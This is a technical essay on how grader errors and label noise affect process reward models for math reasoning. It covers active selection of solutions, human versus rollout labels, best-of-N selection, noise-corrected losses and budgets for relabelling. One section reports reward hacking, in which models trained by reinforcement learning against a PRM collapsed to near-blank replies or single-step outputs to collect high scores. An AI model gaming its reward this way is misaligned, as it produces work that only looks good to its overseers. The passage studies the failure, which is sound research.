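### Grading the most convincing wrong solutions

Lightman and colleagues mostly gave graders solutions that their latest PRM had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and they retrained the PRM between rounds of labelling. Choosing these solutions makes sense because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each of them wrongly. Labelling that step should improve the PRM more than labelling an obvious mistake.

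However, the PRM was trained on the same graders' earlier labels. If it approves the kinds of errors that graders tend to miss, then selecting solutions it approves gives the graders more of those errors. Suppose 80% of wrong solutions contain a clear error that graders miss 5% of the time, and the other 20% contain a subtle one that they miss 70% of the time. In a random sample of wrong solutions, graders would miss 18% of the errors. Now suppose the PRM approves each kind of error as often as the graders do, and the project grades only the wrong solutions that the PRM approves. Subtle errors then make up 78% of the sample, and graders miss 56% of the errors.

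The real effect was probably smaller, because graders who knew the answer was wrong had a reason to keep looking for the error. Estimating how much smaller would require accuracy figures for those graders.

Lightman's team estimated that this kind of selection made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient, but the estimate comes from a smaller experiment in which the large PRM, not people, supplied the labels. It therefore doesn't account for any extra mistakes people might make on convincing solutions, which is the main possible drawback of selecting them. During that experiment, the team also tried retraining the PRM that selected solutions, but the results were unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the final models were no better.

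The selection also favors correct solutions that the automatic answer checker has wrongly failed, for example over formatting, because a good PRM will rate them highly. Graders who trust the checker may then look for an error that isn't there.

### Human, model and rollout labels compared

The experiments below test the effect of label noise indirectly, by comparing labels from different sources whose error rates nobody knows. A direct test would involve training three PRMs: one on the original PRM800K, one on a copy with a known share of labels flipped at random, and one on a copy with the same number of labels flipped, but only on steps with subtle errors.

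In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from people, from a language model acting as judge, and from rollouts, in which a model finishes the solution from each step. For the rollout labels, the team counted a step as correct if any of eight rollouts from it reached the known answer. The team also tested Math-Shepherd, an existing set of rollout labels.

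| Source of labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

F1 here combines how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it passes a flawless one. Training on the human labels gave a much higher F1, even though that dataset was the smallest. The advantage was largest on Olympiad-level problems. But on GSM8K, Qwen's rollout labels gave a higher F1 than the human ones, 74.0 against 68.2.

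The two 860,000-sample datasets contain the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them is good evidence that the judge's labels were more useful than the rollouts'. The human labels' 10-point lead over the judge's is harder to interpret because PRM800K contains different solutions. A different model wrote them, they all answer MATH problems, and Lightman's team chose most of them because they were convincing. The sample counts may not be comparable either, since PRM800K has 264,000 "samples" here but only about 75,000 solutions after its creators' filtering. People also labeled ProcessBench, using a similar first-error rule, so a PRM trained on human labels may score higher partly because it matches the test's standard.

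The comparison also doesn't show how noisy the human labels were. Human labels with many mistakes could still beat automatic labels with more mistakes, or more harmful ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that rollouts reward a bad step when the model later corrects itself, and penalise a good step when the later reasoning fails. The automatic label therefore depends on which model finishes the solution, while a person can judge the step itself.

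PRMs trained on human labels and on rollout labels differ most clearly on ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a flawed step. The PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K located about a third of those 521 errors, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located fewer than 4%. The first PRM evidently learned something about reasoning from the human labels that the second didn't learn from rollouts, even though PRM800K's labellers graded few solutions with right answers.

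None of this shows in the last column of the table, where all four PRMs picked slightly fewer right answers than a majority vote among the eight solutions, which got 66.2%. The PRM trained on human labels came third, a point behind the one trained on Qwen's rollouts. The Qwen team argues that judging a PRM by the final answers it picks penalises it for rejecting right answers reached by bad reasoning, which is what a PRM is supposed to do.

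A one-point gap could also be noise. *SCAN* (2025) retested the PRM trained on PRM800K on a new set of solutions, scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores. The PRM averaged 69.3% over four test sets, while Qwen's figures for the same four sets average about 68.9%. A difference of about 0.4 points can therefore come from the test setup alone.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

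A PRM that makes few mistakes can still lead to bad choices, because picking the highest-scoring solution favours mistakes that raise a score. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions contain an error but get a higher score from the PRM than any sound solution. With 8 solutions to choose from, there is an 8% chance that one of these flawed solutions is picked. The chance rises to 63% with 100 solutions and nearly 100% with 1,000, even though the PRM's accuracy stays the same.

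Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive a ceiling for a simpler case, in which the PRM only passes or rejects each solution. If a share p of solutions are correct, and the PRM passes every correct solution and a share a of the wrong ones, then as the number of solutions grows, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

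If 20% of the generated solutions are correct (p = 0.2) and the PRM passes 10% of the wrong ones (a = 0.1), the ceiling on the accuracy of the selected solution is 71%. If the PRM passes 30% of the wrong ones, the ceiling falls to 45%, and generating more solutions doesn't raise it.

Rejecting correct solutions also lowers a PRM's ceiling, at least when the PRM passes some wrong ones. If the PRM with the 71% ceiling also rejects half of the correct solutions, its ceiling falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.08), or 56%, because correct solutions make up a smaller share of those it passes. The paper concludes that rejecting correct solutions merely slows the search, but its proof covers only a PRM that never passes a wrong solution.

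In Lightman and colleagues' test, the PRM's choices kept improving as the number of solutions rose to 1,860, so high-scoring wrong answers must have been fairly rare. But on the easiest fifth of the problems, their outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions increased. The test checked only final answers, so it would not have shown whether the PRM increasingly chose solutions with right answers but bad reasoning.

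A PRM can approve a wrong step for reasons other than wrong labels. In one of Lightman's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solver counts five ways to exchange the same colour, but Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from, so there are ten. The PRM approved this step. It may have learned from graders who missed similar errors, or it may not have been good enough at counting.

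Agrawal's team instead attributes such mistakes to the high share of correct steps in the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of steps are labelled correct. If a PRM can't classify a step reliably, cross-entropy training pushes its score for that step towards this base rate. The step then counts as correct at a cutoff of 0.5, even if every label in the dataset is accurate. The team reports that one of Qwen's released PRMs classified 69% of the incorrect steps in the PRMBench test set as correct. That PRM was trained on labels on which rollouts and a model judge agreed, so the 69% doesn't measure human label noise.

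### Training a model against the PRM

Reinforcement learning also favours a PRM's mistakes, and it changes the model that writes the solutions so that it makes more of the errors the PRM approves. In a standard version of the method, which Agrawal and colleagues use to explain the danger, the ideal trained model would choose each step with probability

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

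where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Return to the subtle error that scores 0.70 and the unfamiliar but correct method that scores 0.60. If the model used to choose them equally often and β is 0.1, it will now choose the error e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as often as the correct method. At β = 0.05, it will choose the error about 7.4 times as often. Purely random label noise would shrink the difference between good and bad steps, which slows learning, but it would still favour the good ones.

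*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* includes an experiment that comes close to relabelling PRM800K. The researchers trained one PRM on the human labels. They trained a second on the same solutions without the labels, using the probabilities that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Judged against the human labels, the second PRM did poorly, finding the first marked error in only 33% of PRM800K's flawed solutions and accepting 65% of the flawless ones. Yet the two PRMs did about equally well at choosing the best of eight solutions, with 60.0% right answers for the human-labelled PRM and 60.1% for the other.

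The human-labelled and unsupervised PRMs behaved very differently in reinforcement learning, where the reward for a solution was roughly its lowest step score. All three models trained against the human-labelled PRM exploited it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds of training, and a smaller version collapsed after several hundred. The models came to write nothing, or almost nothing, because the PRM gave a nearly blank reply a reward of about 0.65. The two Qwen2.5-Math models did not collapse in this way when trained against the unsupervised PRM, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited it by writing one correct opening step and stopping.

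To find out whether the labels or the training method caused the difference, the researchers had the unsupervised PRM label the PRM800K solutions and trained a third PRM on those labels with the ordinary supervised method. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this PRM too, but by putting a complete solution into a single long step instead of writing blank replies. The researchers conclude that the pattern of labels mainly determines which exploit appears.

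The experiment shows that labels which agree better with people can produce a PRM that is easier to exploit. It doesn't show that the human labels were wrong. A PRM trained on perfectly accurate labels could still learn to give short, harmless text a good score, since graders presumably saw few blank solutions and an opening line that makes no false claim is usually correct. The experiment also tested the third PRM on only one model.

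Agrawal's team tested whether a PRM that approves fewer incorrect steps is a better source of rewards. They retrained Qwen's PRM to compare right and wrong steps directly, which cut its approval of incorrect steps on PRMBench from 69% to 47% but raised its rejection of correct ones from 4% to 13%. A small model trained against the new PRM solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems, up from 31.2% with the old one. The small model's scores also rose on MATH and on AMC, another competition set, but fell slightly on two other benchmarks and stayed at zero on AIME. The two PRMs also differed in training data and loss, so approving fewer incorrect steps may not explain the whole gain.

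Uesato and colleagues found less cause for alarm in an older experiment. They generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one that their PRM scored highest, and trained the model on the resulting solutions. Among the new model's solutions with right answers, 3.8% had a process error, compared with 3.5% when the team used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. This small rise could be an early sign that the model was exploiting the PRM, or it could be chance. Both rates fall to 0.5% if an error counts only when both graders reported it, and they rise to 7.1% and 6.5% if one report is enough.

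### Testing a PRM on noisy labels

Wrong labels in a test set cap a PRM's score, just as they capped GPT-5's on the Open Proof Corpus. Suppose a test marks the wrong step as the first error in 10% of its flawed solutions. A PRM that finds the true first error 80% of the time would score about 72% on those solutions if its mistakes were independent of the test's. Raising its true accuracy to 90% would add only 9 points to its score.

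If the PRM misses the same errors as the graders, its score can be too high instead. Suppose a test has 1,000 solutions, half of them flawed, and its graders missed the error in 50 of the flawed ones. The labels then mark 450 solutions as flawed and 550 as flawless. A faultless PRM finds all 450 marked errors but agrees with only 500 of the 550 "flawless" labels, because it also finds the 50 errors that the graders missed. Its F1 is about 95. A PRM that misses only those 50 errors gets an F1 of 100.

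When the people who labeled a test made the same mistakes as the people who labeled a PRM's training data, that PRM can outscore a more accurate one, and the scores won't reveal the error. A PRM trained on human labels is most likely to benefit, so shared mistakes could explain some of the human labels' lead in the Qwen comparison. Someone could check this by rereading the ProcessBench solutions that are labeled error-free but that PRMs trained on other kinds of labels reject.

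## Training on labels known to be partly wrong

A team that knows some of its training labels are wrong can send the doubtful ones back to graders, spend that money on grading new solutions instead, or keep all the labels and change how it trains the PRM on them.

### Which labels to send back

One way to find labels that may be wrong is to train a model on all the labels and see which ones it fits worst. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tried this on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They stopped training before the model could memorise individual labels, ranked the examples by loss, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 with the highest loss. In a PRM's training data, a step that the grader passed but the model scores at 0.02 has a loss of 3.9, so it would rank near the top.

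On the sentiment task, 56.8% of the labels chosen this way were wrong, compared with 19% of those chosen by the model's average confidence in the given label throughout training. Relabelling randomly chosen examples gave lower scores on all four tasks than not relabelling at all, because the extra labels left less money for new examples.

However, this method can make shared mistakes worse. Suppose graders mark 70 of 100 subtle errors as correct steps, so the PRM learns to score all 100 at 0.70. The 70 wrong labels then have a loss of 0.36 each, and the 30 right ones have a loss of 1.20 each. The ranking therefore sends the right labels back for regrading first. If two more graders who also miss 70% of these errors grade those 30 steps, and the majority of the three grades decides, about 15 of the right labels will become wrong.

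Rechecking only the steps where the model and the graders disagree can only move labels towards the model's opinion, so a project should also reread a random sample of the steps where they agree. The second reader should see the first grader's reason but not the model's score, and should preferably have more expertise. A model other than the one being trained could also choose which steps to reread. When Chen and colleagues used one model to find suspicious labels and another for the final training, performance barely fell.

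Disagreements between graders don't depend on a model. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a procedure that labels every item once, then gives each further label to the item whose combined label is most uncertain. For step grading, the uncertainty estimate should account for the problem's difficulty, or the procedure will give too few labels to hard solutions that the first grader confidently passed.

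The project should also reread solutions that have a right answer but a flagged step. They contain the process errors that automatic labels usually miss, but many of the flags may be wrong, since Uesato's graders usually disagreed about which of these solutions to reject. Some of the solutions that graders passed should be reread too.

### Training on split votes

If several people graded each step, the PRM can learn from the share who passed it instead of from the majority verdict. This share, v, is a soft label, and it replaces y in the usual loss:

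loss = −[v log s + (1 − v) log(1 − s)]

Suppose two of three graders pass a step, so v = 2/3. The loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the PRM also scores the step at 2/3. A score of 0.95 gives a loss of 1.03. With the majority label, y = 1, the same score would give a loss of 0.05, and training would push the score higher.

Soft labels don't fix the mislabeling of errors that graders tend to miss. The loss above is the average of the losses for the three verdicts. If each grader misses 70% of subtle errors, the average soft label for those errors is 0.70, the same as the average label from one grader. If the graders err independently, majority votes would do worse on these errors, passing 78% of them. They would do better on clear errors that each grader misses 5% of the time, passing fewer than 1%.

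A split vote can be useful information when a step is ambiguous. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) gives the example of deciding from a photo whether someone is an adult. Even fully reliable workers may disagree, and the share who say "adult" shows how unclear the photo is. Careful readers may likewise disagree about a proof step that leaves a large but fillable gap, and a PRM score of 2/3 could reasonably mean that a third of them would object.

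If one of three graders passes "7 × 24 = 158", the soft label should be 0, not 1/3. Accidental errors can easily split graders this way. If each of the three graders independently rejects 3% of clearly correct steps, 8.5% of those steps will get exactly one rejection.

To tell the two cases apart, a project can show the dissenting grader the others' reasons. If she immediately sees her mistake, the split probably came from an oversight. If she understands the objection and keeps her verdict, the rules may be unclear. A project can't do this for every split, but it can check a sample and see whether a few graders cause most of the splits.

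Estimates of each grader's accuracy also give better soft labels than raw vote shares do. In the earlier example, where one careful grader rejected a step and two hasty ones passed it, the step had a 39% chance of being correct, so its soft label should be 0.39 instead of 2/3.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a project knows its false alarm rate f and miss rate m, it can rearrange the formula for P(labelled correct) to recover q, the probability that a step is really correct:

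q = (P(labelled correct) − m) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.03 and m = 0.3, a PRM score of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.67, or about 0.75. This assumes that the PRM has learned the label probabilities accurately. The division also magnifies any error in the score, so an error of 0.02 becomes 0.03, or 0.07 if m is 0.7.

A developer can also build the correction into training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, look for a loss that, averaged over the graders' mistakes, equals the loss that faultless labels would have given. Let L₁ be the new loss for a step labelled correct and L₀ the new loss for a step labelled incorrect. For a correct step and an incorrect step respectively, the two losses have to satisfy

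(1 − f)L₁ + fL₀ = −log s

mL₁ + (1 − m)L₀ = −log(1 − s)

Solving these equations gives

L₁ = [−(1 − m) log s + f log(1 − s)] / (1 − f − m)

L₀ = [−(1 − f) log(1 − s) + m log s] / (1 − f − m)

The corrected loss can be negative. With the same error rates, a rejected step that the PRM scores at 0.01 has a loss of about −2.0, and the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 0. A large PRM that memorises which steps graders rejected could therefore keep lowering its loss without getting better at finding errors. The proof by Natarajan and colleagues assumes a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is bounded only if the developer limits how close scores can get to 0 or 1.

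Their other method avoids negative losses by weighting the two labels differently. With these error rates, acceptances get a weight of 0.365 and rejections 0.635. Rejections count for more because the grader misses 30% of errors but rarely rejects a correct step. With a cutoff of 0.5, a perfectly fitted PRM trained this way makes the same decisions as one trained without the weights and used with a cutoff of 0.635.

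On an artificial dataset, the methods reached over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels flipped at random. But a related correction, which learns the error rates during training, helped little with real human labels. When Chen and colleagues tested it on three tasks with such labels, it changed the average score by at most 0.3 points compared with ordinary training, and on one task it lowered the score.

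All these corrections need reasonably accurate estimates of graders' error rates, a requirement that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in using them. A single average isn't enough if graders miss some kinds of error much more often than others. In the earlier example, graders miss 5% of clear errors and 70% of subtle ones, which averages to 18% when a fifth of errors are subtle. The false alarm rate is again 3%.

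| Step | PRM score | After correction with m = 0.18 | What it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Clear error | 0.05 | −0.16, so treated as 0 | 0 |
| Subtle error | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0 |

The correction hardly changes the score of the subtle error, which still passes a cutoff of 0.5. Using m = 0.70 for that step would correctly lower its score to 0, but the developer would need to know that any error in this step would be subtle. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) gives a form of the correction in which error rates can differ for every item, but someone still has to estimate them.

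For step labels, estimating a separate grader error rate for each kind of step might be practical. For example, when a step that concludes a case analysis is wrong, an omitted case is a likely reason. The project could plant omissions like this to measure how often graders miss them, then use that rate for every such step. Nobody seems to have tested this on a PRM.

### SCAN

Two recent methods try to make PRM training less sensitive to wrong labels. Both use rollout labels. *SCAN* prepares its labels as follows:

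1. A small model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem. The share with right answers is its "self-confidence" on that problem.
2. On problems where self-confidence is high, right-answer solutions go into the training data with every step labelled correct.
3. For wrong-answer solutions to those problems, the model makes eight attempts to finish from each step. The first step from which every attempt fails counts as the first error.
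4. The two steps before that error get soft labels, equal to the share of successful attempts divided by self-confidence, with a maximum of 1. Earlier steps are simply labelled correct.

For example, if three of eight attempts succeed and self-confidence is 0.8, the soft label is 0.375 / 0.8, or about 0.47. Softening the labels just before the supposed error makes sense because rollouts sometimes correct a wrong step, which makes the error appear later than it is.

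The headline gain on ProcessBench, from an F1 of 19.9 to 59.1, is measured against the PRM's base model, which the team only prompted to find errors. A fairer test compared two PRMs trained on 100,000 samples each, both with additional filtering by a stronger model. The cleaner labels raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8 in that test.

The team also tested the PRM on 60 errors, 20 of each type. It handled 15 of the calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of the logical errors and 10 of the conceptual ones. It still had trouble with some of the errors that people probably find hard.

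### Replacing labels with the model's scores

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* starts by having a language model read the successful rollouts. If a rollout succeeded only because it explicitly corrected the step being labeled, it no longer counts as evidence that the step was right. This raised the PRM's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3.

The team then trained the PRM in several rounds. After each round, they replaced a label with the PRM's score if the two differed by more than a threshold, then retrained on the new labels. The threshold fell from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. F1 rose to 57.4.

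The method assumes that when the model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. The paper's justification is that little noise remains after the first stage. In the paper's comparison, however, the filtered rollout labels matched PRM800K's human labels only about 67% to 71% of the time. The labels were much noisier than the justification requires, though the method still improved the PRM.

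Average F1 also doesn't show how these PRMs behave on harder problems. The table adds *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which labelled every step by whether the final answer was correct and let the model assign part of its probability to a "buffer" between right and wrong. The middle columns cover the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench.

| Training labels | First errors found | Flawless solutions passed | Average F1, all four sets |
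|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, PRM800K | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |
| Rollouts, softened before the error | 44.2% | 47.8% | 59.1 |
| Rollouts, filtered and replaced in rounds | 35.8% | 60.5% | 57.4 |
| Final answers, with a buffer | 27.4% | 67.8% | 53.0 |

PRMs trained with two of the automatic methods have a higher average F1 than those trained on human labels, but they reject far more flawless solutions to Olympiad problems. The buffer also contributed less to FreePRM's result than it might appear to. In tests with a fifth of the data, the version the team used raised F1 from 28.5 to 34.3, and giving more weight to each solution's last step raised it to 49.1.

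### What would work for human labels

Filtering out self-corrections fixes a problem specific to rollouts, so it doesn't apply to human votes. Neither does dividing by self-confidence, although a project could similarly give more weight to graders on problems they have shown they can solve.

Softening labels near the first error seems more promising. When both of Fang's graders rejected a solution, they chose the same step or neighbouring steps about 77% of the time. People can place an error too early or too late, so the labels on both sides of the marked step are uncertain. If the project discards everything after the first error, it can soften only the labels on the earlier side unless it collects more.

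Replacing labels with the PRM's scores could correct scattered mistakes but make systematic ones worse. Suppose graders miss 5% of one kind of error and 80% of another, and the PRM fits its labels perfectly in every round. The PRM's score for the first kind starts at 0.05. Replacing the 5% of labels that are wrongly "correct" with that score, then retraining, lowers it to almost 0. The score for the second kind starts at 0.80. Replacing the 20% of labels that are rightly "incorrect" with 0.80, then retraining, raises it to 0.96. After the last round it reaches 0.99, and nearly all the evidence from the graders who noticed the error is gone.

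A project that uses this method on human labels should at least leave adjudicated labels and planted errors unchanged. It should also test the resulting PRM on each kind of planted error, because average accuracy could rise while the PRM gets worse at finding subtle errors.

### More labels or better labels

For a given number of grades, grading each solution several times makes the labels more reliable but covers fewer solutions. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, argues that labelling each example once is better when graders' accuracy is above some threshold and there are plenty of unlabelled examples. Step-labelling projects usually have plenty, since models can easily write new solutions.

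Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off with a budget of 12,000 labels. The table gives average scores across the models they trained. "Inference" means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Use of the budget | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, labelled once | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 examples, labelled three times | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
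| 10,000 examples, with two extra labels for the 1,000 most suspicious | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Labelling everything once beat labelling everything three times for every model and task. Targeted relabelling scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than single labels, but scores typically varied by about 0.5 to 4.5 points between training runs, so the evidence for targeted relabelling is weaker. On the sentiment task, the best split used two thirds of the budget on first labels and the rest on relabelling.

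A rough calculation for step grading also suggests that grading more examples once helps more than having three people grade each example. In the bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the part of the error that comes from limited data is proportional to 1 / (1 − f − m), and for many models it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With f = 0.03 and m = 0.3, a majority vote of three independent graders raises 1 − f − m by about 17%, from 0.67 to 0.78. Spending the same money on three times as many examples raises the square root of their number by 73%. This compares upper limits on the error, not the error itself, and the graders' mistakes may not be independent.

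Beyond some point, adding more examples also stops helping much. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, started with 565,000 solutions to problems that include images and selected the 10% with the best mixture of correct and incorrect steps and the most reliable "correct" labels. A PRM trained on this 10% matched one trained on the full set. The labels came from rollouts, and fewer than 4% of the steps were labelled as incorrect, so a human-labelled set with more incorrect steps may have less data that can safely be left out.

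None of these experiments compares grading human-labeled steps once with grading them twice, so this advice is tentative. For training data, a project should probably grade most solutions once and reserve a sixth to a third of its budget for regrading. If its graders systematically miss certain errors, it should spend that money on better graders instead. Every solution in a test set still needs to be graded carefully several times.

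### What a released dataset should document

People who reuse a dataset can't choose between these methods without knowing how its labels went wrong. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) already had to do extra work to convert PRM800K's neutral label into separate labels for several kinds of error. It treated neutral steps as free of errors but not optimal, which fits only one of the label's two published definitions.

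| What to publish | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The full grading rules, with examples and the date of each change | To interpret disputed cases and combine the labels with other data |
| How the project screened and removed graders | To judge who the labels represent |
| Every grader's original label, with an anonymous grader number | To calculate soft labels or estimate each grader's error rates |
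| Agreement before any filtering, with the full counts | To see how much disagreement the final labels hide |
| Miss rates for each kind of error, and false alarm rates | To correct the labels or decide which steps to reread |

The project should report error rates with the number of test items, as in "missed 12 of 40 omitted cases" rather than "30%", so that readers can see how uncertain the rates are. For any step it relabelled, it should keep the old label beside the new one, explain why it chose that step to relabel, and record whether the second reader had seen a model's verdict.

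Uesato and colleagues did some of this in 2022, when they published their rules, their screening methods and the size of the filtered dataset, which had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Measuring miss rates by type of error would have required planting errors or having an expert reread the solutions, which costs more than publishing records the project already has. Even a few dozen planted errors of each kind would be enough to reveal a miss rate as high as 70%.
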